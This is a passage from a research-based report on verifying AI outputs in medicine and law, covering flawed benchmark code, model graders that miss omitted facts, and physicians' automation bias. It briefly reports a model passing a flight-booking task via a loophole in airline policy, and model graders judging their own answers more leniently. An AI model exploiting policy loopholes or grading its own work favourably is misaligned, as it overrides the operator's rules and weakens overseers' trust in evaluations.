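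The code that applies the rule can also be wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared all 55 of the benchmark's calculators with their clinical sources, with help from AI models, and found more than 20 errors. In a score for long-term illness, a misspelling ("liver_diease") meant that patients with liver disease received no points for that condition.

Another error would be dangerous in a dose check. A calculator that converts opioids into an equivalent daily dose of morphine multiplied the strength of a fentanyl patch by 0.13 instead of 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour is equivalent to 60 mg of morphine a day, but the code gives 3.25 mg. If a hospital used the code to enforce a limit of 50 mg a day, it would not flag this patch or any dose below about 385 micrograms an hour, which is equivalent to more than 900 mg of morphine a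 day.

### A right answer in an unexpected form

Exact checks also reject good work. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, that require a script but don't specify where to save it, even though the tests look in only one place. In medicine, there may be more than one valid formula. MELD, a score for liver disease severity, has a newer version, MELD 3.0, and Krohn-Grimberghe found that a model could use one version when the benchmark's answer was based on another.

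Whether an answer was right is sometimes debatable. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on one benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one, though an airline might prefer the check as written.

Each of these false alarms may be minor, but a team that gets too many will be tempted to loosen the rule, which can let real failures through. Liu and colleagues created one of their test errors by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". The strings differ by one character in 15, so a fuzzy match that allows small typing differences would probably accept the wrong page.

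### A measure of something else

Often nobody can write a rule for what matters, so an exact check measures something easier. Researchers commonly score an AI-written radiology report by comparing it with a radiologist's. The BLEU metric counts the words and short phrases the two reports share. RadGraph F1 compares the findings in each report and the relations between them, and CheXbert F1 compares labels for 14 chest conditions. Both use trained models to extract this information but compare it by a fixed rule.

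In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores track clinical importance. They built 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports by having an AI model rewrite real ones, and clinicians reviewed the results. Half the pairs contain a clinically significant error, such as a 3 cm mass becoming 8 cm. The rest contain harmless changes, such as "new left retrocardiac opacity" becoming "new opacity behind the heart on the left side". A useful metric would give the harmless changes higher scores than the errors.

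A follow-up paper, *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used each metric to sort the same pairs into serious and harmless, with a cut-off chosen to balance the two kinds of mistake. Guessing would get half right.

| Metric | Average score, serious errors | Average score, harmless changes | Pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 19% |
| RadGraph | 81.4 | 58.6 | 28.5% |
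| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 | 48% |

BLEU gives the wrong verdict 81% of the time, partly because of how Li and colleagues built the test. They kept most of the surrounding text in pairs with serious errors but often cut it from pairs with harmless changes, which makes the harmless changes look larger. The gap would probably be smaller on full reports.

The underlying problem would remain, because changing "3" to "8" in a 60-word report leaves 59 words the same, while a harmless rewording usually changes several. CheXbert has a different weakness, since a mass can more than double in size without changing any of its 14 labels.

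Model graders did better on these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 91.5% of the serious errors and accepted 84% of the harmless changes. Of the other models that Lu and colleagues prompted directly, however, most accepted fewer than 65% of the harmless changes.

Even a check with a correct answer key can measure the wrong thing. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave the model GLM-4.6V the formula for each MedCalc-Bench question, its accuracy rose from 52% to 82%. Much of the original test had apparently measured whether the model remembered formulas, which a doctor would look up.

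### A case that exists and a case that supports the claim

A citation lookup has a similar limit, because a real case may not support the argument it is cited for. Invented cases get most of the attention. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

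The number of cases Charlotin logs each quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but the models have not improved steadily. When Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks, the share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in 2025.

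Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations famous. A lookup that checks whether a cited case exists is designed to catch only the ten fabrications.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how hard it is to detect wrong citations to real cases. Verma took real citations and either swapped in a different real case or changed only the page number. A lookup that checks only whether the case exists would miss all of these errors. AI models that read the cited text caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it discussed a related topic.

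The models with the highest catch rates tended to raise more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but flagged 35% of the correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. Newer models may do better. Some of the planted errors may have been acceptable citations, since legal analysts who checked a small sample of the opinions agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time.

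A revision can pass an exact check without fixing the failure. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which one side told the court that the other's brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer responsible filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. Code that compares quotations with the original opinions would have flagged the first version and passed the second.

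A source can be real, relevant and correctly quoted without supporting the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of citing a federal appeals rule to support the claim that parties have a 30-day deadline. The rule contains that deadline, but the claim is too broad because parties have 60 days when the US government is involved.

Hicks recommends a careful read of the cited case to catch misstatements like these. Cases that a later court has overturned can be caught with a citator, a service that tracks whether a decision is still good law. Catching weak arguments takes a lawyer who knows the client. Courts may not always separate these tasks so clearly. A 2026 change to one state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately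 cited". A lookup can confirm that they exist, but "accurately cited" could mean anything from a correct page number to a fair account of what the court decided.

### When an exact check can stand alone

An exact check can be the only grader for a class of failures if someone can fully specify those failures, the check has the data it needs, and the team has tested the check on planted errors.

An exact check has to test for the failure the organisation cares about. "More than 4 g of paracetamol a day" can be written as a rule, but "the wrong dose for this patient" can't, because the right dose may depend on the patient's weight, liver and other medicines in ways that nobody has written down.

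Even a correct rule can give wrong results when data is missing. In the test set that Liu and colleagues used, 132 correct citations returned no result on CourtListener, so a check that treated every missing citation as invented would have flagged them all. GPT-5, which could search elsewhere, flagged only 25% of them. Page numbers are even harder to check, since about a fifth of the opinions that the AI agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. When data is missing, the code needs a third verdict, "could not check", that sends the citation to another grader. The same applies to the dose check when a prescription doesn't state how often to take the drug.

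Planted errors should include values just above and below each limit, unusual units and missing fields. The tests should also include some correct outputs in odd formats to check for false alarms. The expected verdicts must come from a source other than the code being tested. MedCalc-Bench's scripts produced its answer key, so comparing them with that key would not have revealed any errors. Scoring one invented patient with liver disease by hand from the published formula would have exposed the misspelling.

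By this standard, a lookup in a sufficiently complete database is enough on its own to catch invented cases, but not real cases that are misused. The ledger check is enough on its own to establish whether the $4.2 million matches the books. If the next sentence of the report attributes the revenue to new customers, that claim needs a separate check.

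## Model graders and what they miss

A grader has to be able to read to check whether new customers drove the quarter's revenue, or whether a clinical note fairly describes what the patient said. Model graders are fast and cheap, and in several clinical tests their verdicts have been close to physicians'. But most of those tests measured agreement, and a grader can have high overall agreement while missing one kind of failure very often.

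### How a model grader reaches a verdict

A model grader's prompt contains the output to judge, evidence to compare it with and instructions for judging. Code then turns the model's reply into a pass or a flag. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that nearly all relied on prompting, sometimes with additions such as retrieved documents or several models voting.

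*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, built to check a virtual assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. For each answer, the grader receives the patient's question, the procedure and excerpts from approved guidance. Its prompt sets out a decision tree in which the model first decides whether the question falls within the assistant's remit. If it does, the model judges whether the answer is accurate, complete and safe. If it doesn't, the model judges whether the assistant properly declined. The grader returns a label, the reasons for it, the supporting guidance, the severity of any safety concern and a confidence level.

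The evidence a grader is given limits what it can catch. When no guidance applied, the Mayo grader relied on the model's general medical knowledge. A grader given a scribe's note without the transcript could use the same kind of knowledge to flag an implausible dose, but it could not detect that the note left out an allergy the patient had mentioned.

The rubric defines what counts as a failure, and a vague one makes verdicts unstable. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of clinical details without written definitions, the models had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, although they were a different pair grading different details. But longer instructions can make a grader worse. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large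 language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, gave six models the codebook used to train the human raters, and every model's quality scores moved further from the experts' scores.

A model grader's verdict can be a score for one text, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy, or a choice between two texts. A choice helps a hospital compare two scribes but doesn't establish that either one's note is safe to file. A gate needs a pass-or-fail answer to a question such as "Does the section contain an error?"

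Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a pass or a flag. Fox and colleagues asked the model GPT-5.4 to check notes for accuracy and completeness. When it had to answer yes or no, it flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact and 32% of the complete ones. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 and code flagged everything at 7 or below, the figures were 5% and 6%. Neither method was much good at telling the two kinds of note apart, although the first looks stricter.

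### Close agreement with physicians

Some of the best-known evidence for model graders comes from Croxford and colleagues, who tested them on summaries of patients' medical records in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. They compared the models' scores with those of expert clinicians on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians, as Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in healthcare. This statistic measures how closely raters agree when they score the same items, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The median difference between the model's scores and the clinicians' was zero.

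The model took 22 seconds to assess each summary, and physicians took about 10 minutes. In an eight-hour day, one copy of the model could assess about 1,300 summaries and a physician could assess 48. The correlation, though, measures how closely the model's quality scores matched the physicians', not how often the model missed a failure.

Genovese and colleagues also describe VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues that splits an account of a hospital stay into separate statements and checks each one against the patient's record. In its best set-up, it matched the clinicians' reference labels on 92.7% of statements. Agreement among the clinicians ranged from 66.6% to 88.5%, depending on the kind of statement. Labelling the 13,290 statements took the clinicians 1,618 hours, which is why automating the work is appealing.

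The Mayo Clinic test is stronger evidence for use in practice, because it used 1,285 exchanges with 112 real patients. The team refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then left it unchanged. Two physicians independently classified each of the assistant's answers and resolved disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help if necessary. The grader chose the same label as the physicians, out of four options, in 93.1% of cases (kappa 0.852).

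The physicians judged 357 of the answers wrong. The grader passed 35 of those, a miss rate of 9.8%, and flagged 50 of the 928 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The paper's sensitivity figure of 94.6% is easy to misread because Collaco and colleagues treat a correct answer as the thing to detect. A hospital worried about bad advice needs their specificity figure of 90.2%, which is the share of wrong answers that the grader flagged.

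These rates are good, but they don't show whether the grader can work alone. Suppose an expert reread the 913 answers it passed, at an invented price of $15 each, and caught 65% of the remaining errors. The expert would find one error in every 40 answers, at a cost of about $600 per error. Wrong advice about which medicines to stop before surgery could easily do more than $600 worth of harm.

Because the assistant was wrong 28% of the time, 87% of the grader's flags were real errors. If the assistant had been wrong 1% of the time, about 14% of the flags would have been real. Some of the false alarms may still have been useful, since half were for answers the grader marked as incomplete or not specific enough.

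### Failures behind high agreement

It is hard to compare a model with physicians fairly. The VeriFact comparison measured how often the model agreed with the clinicians' shared verdict, but how often the clinicians agreed with one another. The model had the easier target, because a shared verdict evens out individual mistakes.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 exam-style questions with five AI-written answers each, and had ten physicians judge the answers to 200 of the questions. They compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best of nine model graders, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the whole panel. Average agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.612, so using that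 figure as the benchmark would have made the model appear to outperform the physicians.

Kappa is a fair measure of agreement, but it excludes abstentions and so can miss clinical caution. The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 answers. In a clinic, a physician who abstained would pass the case to someone better qualified, but these models would give a firm verdict on every case. The questions came from medical students' flashcards and the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might abstain more with real records or more time to reason.

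Philipp and colleagues also found that four of the five models that graded their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more lenient than unrelated models grading the same answers. The Mayo Clinic's assistant and its grader both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a reason to also test that grader on another model's answers.

Choosing the model grader that agrees most with experts can also mean rejecting the one that misses the fewest failures. In one task of Pakull and colleagues' audit, graders checked 710 sections of AI-written letters that explained a cancer board's recommendations to patients. Two oncologists marked the errors, and a section counted as faulty if either found a major or critical one. Depending on the model and prompt, the graders caught between 13% and 90% of the faulty sections. The one that caught 90%, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, raised so many false alarms that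 it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the oncologists of any grader tested, 0.52 against a median of about 0.84.

A variant of the same model that reasons before answering caught only 62% with the same prompt. Its flags were right more often, but that doesn't make up for the extra misses when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Prompts also affected models differently. Adding worked examples raised one model's catch rate by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8.

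Pakull and colleagues then worked out what would have changed if a well-performing grader had replaced the experts on each task. On the patient letters, the Qwen3 grader would have missed 10.2% of the errors (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). They had picked it for its results on those same letters, so its miss rate on new letters would probably be higher.

On the scoring tasks, a different model, gpt-oss-120b, disagreed with the expert panel's rating 57.2% of the time. Most of its mistakes were ratings that were too high. For summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, the share of accuracy ratings that were too high exceeded the share that were too low by 64 percentage points. When it compared pairs of discharge summaries, it disagreed with the panel on the winner in 41.7% of cases. Swapping the order of the texts changed between 17% and 34% of each model's verdicts.

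All six models in the audit were open-weight, so a hospital can run them on its own computers. Pakull and colleagues chose them because European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies. The results therefore apply most directly to hospitals under that restriction and are weaker evidence about the best commercial models.

Most published tests of clinical graders would not have found these problems. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, 36 did not test for bias, and none tested whether a grader judged the severity of errors correctly.

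### Missing facts

Early evidence suggested that model graders do worse on omissions, which leave them no text to check. In a study by Diekmann and colleagues, which Genovese and colleagues summarise, five older open-weight models judged answers to patients' health questions. Their accuracy averaged 95% for inappropriate or incorrect content but 68% for missing content.

Fox and colleagues measured the gap directly, using GPT-5.4 as the main grader. They did the work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and one of the fixes they recommend is their own design, so they have an interest in finding ordinary graders inadequate. But they also reported that Composo's own production grader failed, and they published the test notes, the prompts and most of the verdicts.

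They first needed notes that were certain to be missing a particular fact. Public datasets pair practice consultations with notes written by clinicians, and researchers commonly use those notes as an answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of the notes with their transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging about 11 per note in one dataset and 7 in the other. Most discrepancies were missing facts, but some notes stated a tentative judgement as certain. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what people said. Still, a grader that correctly reported a missing fact could lose marks against such a key, much as correct scores did against MedCalc-Bench's wrong answers.

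The researchers therefore built a key from the transcripts. One AI model listed the facts that each transcript established, and others checked the list. To test this method, the researchers had the model extract facts from consultations for which people had already written lists, and it recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts. They then used models to repair the notes and made flawed copies with one change each, producing 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, which made it difficult to remove a fact completely, so some trace of it remains in many of the pairs.

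Each grader judged the flawed note and its complete version separately. Fox and colleagues measured how often the flawed note got the worse verdict, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Across eight versions of the grader, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

A hospital has no complete copy of the same note to compare against, so it would do worse than this. When notes were graded one at a time, the version with the best result for omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

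### Remedies that failed

Those eight versions already included several obvious remedies. Some told the model to check for completeness as well as accuracy, some asked for a score instead of a yes or no, and some combined eight answers instead of using one. All three changes together raised the result for omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, still too low for a usable grader.

The prompt's wording made a modest difference. The prompt for Composo's production grader stated that "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting this line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes the grader flagged from 13% to 26%, but every version also flagged 12% of complete notes.

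A new instruction can raise a model grader's catch rate just by making it flag more of everything. Fox and colleagues also tested a grader on 300 medical texts that physicians had labelled for wrong statements. Telling the model to also check for completeness raised its catch rate from 88% to 97% and its false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. When they set the thresholds so that both versions had a false-alarm rate of 10%, the catch rates were identical.

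They also tried an automated search called GEPA, in which an AI model repeatedly rewrites the grader's prompt after reading descriptions of the grader's mistakes. On the 20 consultations used to choose the new prompt, the grader caught 25% of omissions with it, compared with 2% with the original. On 47 new consultations, it caught 8% with the new prompt, compared with 13% with the original. A team that tested the new prompt only on the cases used to choose it would have adopted a grader that was probably no better than the old one.

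### Listing the facts and checking each one

It helped to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "does this note record the penicillin allergy?" Fox and colleagues built a four-step pipeline.

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
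3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. Another check looks again for any fact marked absent.
4. Code flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The same idea works in a single prompt. An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that instructed the model to list the facts first and then look for each one. It performed badly, flagging 23% of notes with omissions and 22% of complete notes, because the search ran the model with no reasoning and a short limit on its answer. With reasoning on and a longer limit, the same prompt became the best detector in the study.

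The table compares these two methods with two of the ordinary graders. The last column applies the formula for the share of flags that are real, assuming 10% of notes have an omission.

| Grader | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Flags that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, score, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Ordinary prompt, yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% | 13% |
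| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Single fact-listing prompt, majority of three runs | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% |

A grader that flagged notes at random would be right 10% of the time, so the ordinary prompts add very little. The two fact-based methods are much better, but they still miss 75% and 63% of the flawed notes. They do somewhat better when a note omits a critical fact, catching 40% and 59% of those omissions.

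These miss rates strengthen the case for expert review. If all the failures in the worked example were omissions and the model grader had the same rates as the single prompt, having an expert read every draft would break even at about $3,400 per miss instead of $10,875.

The pipeline costs about 45 cents per note, while one run of the single prompt costs under 5 cents. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and its flags are more informative because they identify the missing fact. A clinician can then look for one allergy, for example, instead of rereading the whole note against the transcript.

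Giving an ordinary grader the list of facts produced only about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact and keeping those verdicts separate. The average complete note contained 95.3% of the listed facts and the average flawed note contained 92.9%, so a single missing fact hardly changes a note's percentage. On the 47 consultations held back for testing, a threshold on that percentage caught 7.6% of omissions. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. In the full set of notes, extending the rule to less important facts raised detection to 59% but flagged 36% of complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

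The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, since adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any true ones. A hospital that used the pipeline would need another grader to catch invented content. The single prompt didn't have this weakness.

Both methods did poorly on notes where a fact had disappeared from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere, such as an allergy missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the treatment plan. The pipeline caught none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt caught four. Some clinicians might accept such a note, but a doctor who checks only the allergy list would be misled.

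The main doubt about the study is whether clinicians would call its omissions failures. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary grader disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. No independent clinician has judged the graders' verdicts.

Fox and colleagues also ran the graders on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census. At the original thresholds, the pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which the census had confirmed no failure. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44% of the same two groups. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the census missed. After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with 5% false alarms, while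 the ordinary grader caught 30% with 10%. On real notes, the single prompt's advantage over the ordinary grader was mostly fewer false alarms, and a hospital could not have relied on a threshold set on the benchmark.

### Newer and stronger models

Stronger models are now available than the ones in these studies. Croxford and colleagues got their result with o3-mini, a model from early 2025, and the Mayo Clinic got its result with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fox and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5.4, but ran it without reasoning in their main test to reflect companies' cost and time limits.

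Better models would probably miss less. Among Philipp and colleagues' graders, kappa ranged from 0.33 for a small open-weight model to 0.69 for Gemini 3 Flash. With one of Fox and colleagues' ordinary prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 20% of omissions with 1% to 4% false alarms. No version of GPT-5.4 did as well with an ordinary prompt. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was still worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. In the paired test, it scored 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions and 0.95 to 0.96 on added or altered content.

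More reasoning had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 with an ordinary prompt, but made almost no difference with a prompt the researchers had written specifically to find omissions. Results for added and altered content also improved, so the gap between those and omissions didn't close, although this comparison included only 20 pairs with added or altered content. In Pakull and colleagues' audit, the reasoning model caught fewer errors than the non-reasoning model.

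A team that upgrades its grader therefore has to measure the miss rate again, separately for omissions and inventions.

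## Expert reviewers and what they miss

Experts can miss failures too, although many organisations treat their review as the safe choice. If a model grader might miss an allergy, for example, a doctor also reads the note, and whatever the doctor accepts counts as correct. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people aren't always effective and consistent reviewers of AI-generated text. The worked example assumed that an expert reading without a flag misses 35% of failures, but doctors missed far more in the best-known test on AI-drafted messages.

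### Errors in messages to patients

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review and edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. Each physician saw 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

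PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-generated drafts missed two-thirds of the four errors on average, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. The others who missed an error edited the draft but left the error in, so a log of edits is poor evidence of a careful check.

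If the expert in the worked example missed two-thirds of failures, they would catch about 7 instead of 13 of the 20 failures that the model grader had passed, even by reading every draft. The break-even would rise from $10,875 to about $21,000 per miss.

Four errors are too few to establish a general miss rate, and the physicians knew that no patient would receive their replies. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, far more than most reviewers would see at work, and people usually miss more when failures are rare. Medical Economics reports that 90% of the physicians trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

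### Following wrong advice

Reviewers miss some errors because they defer to a plausible answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

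Physicians given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For those given flawed suggestions, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the flawed cases, reasoning scores on those were about 23 percentage points lower. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors.

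Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors can be misled, but not whether training helps. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how the misled doctors would have done on their own.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. An experiment that Sánchez describes supports this explanation. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Warning doctors about AI in particular may therefore achieve little if they would accept the same mistake from a colleague.

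Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

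| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society that announced the findings, that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising. The figures don't measure the miss rate in everyday screening, because real systems are wrong much less often and the ratings had no consequences for patients.

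Another reader study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how readers responded when an AI system marked harmless features of brain scans as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experience is enough to prevent automation bias.

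Both studies concern a system that flags the wrong thing, but for missed failures, what reviewers do when the system flags nothing matters more. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set had unusually many AI errors. Still, if the same effect occurs when people read text, telling a doctor that a model grader has passed a note could make the doctor more likely to miss what the grader missed.

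Sánchez suggests that the form of the output may explain some of this. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image with little effort, but checking a written conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This is still a hypothesis, but it would fit the trouble clinicians have with omissions.

Some evidence counts against deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found that the notes of physicians who received AI-prepared material were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison didn't measure whether the physicians caught errors. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from small or weakly designed studies, while large randomised trials found that AI support improved detection in mammography and colonoscopy.

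Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 raised the median diagnostic score only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but one explanation its authors proposed is that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The worked example's assumption that the expert raises no false alarms was therefore generous.

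### When failures are rare

People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with images. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched simulated baggage scans for a target. Participants detected about 93% of targets when 50% of the scans contained one, and 70% when 1% did.

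Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the effect among specialists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal queue of a hospital's screening service. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session that they knew was part of a study.

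The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. So the signs of cancer were visible, but the clinic readers overlooked them.

The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that reviewers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed fewer cancers there. The pattern also matches laboratory findings that when targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one and are more likely to stop searching early. False alarms usually fall too. Here they fell from 27% to 20%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

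Reading text may differ from searching an image. Biro and colleagues suggested that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts to test this. If the effect carries over to text, improving the AI system will make each remaining failure more likely to get past the reviewer. Halving the base rate of failures would then reduce expected loss by less than half.

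### Fatigue, hurry and lost practice

Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. There is less evidence on how much this decline raises the miss rate for AI-drafted text.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. When rushed, the users prioritised finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its answer. Repeated success also made further checking seem less worthwhile. One user became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Others realised only afterwards that they had been careless.

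The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defect made an automatic check fail, participants readily noticed a problem. When the code passed the checks, they often missed the defect but remained highly confident. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not a good reason to skip a second check. The result also suggests that showing reviewers that an exact check has passed is risky, since they may be reassured about failures the check doesn't cover.

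Over time, reviewers may lose the skill the organisation relies on. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found these growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI support and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

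### When experts disagree

Sometimes one doctor flags a reply and another passes it because they disagree about what counts as a failure. Neither has overlooked anything.

For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians judged whether AI replies to health questions met written criteria, such as seeking missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI calculated agreement differently and reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and about the same between physicians and a model grader.

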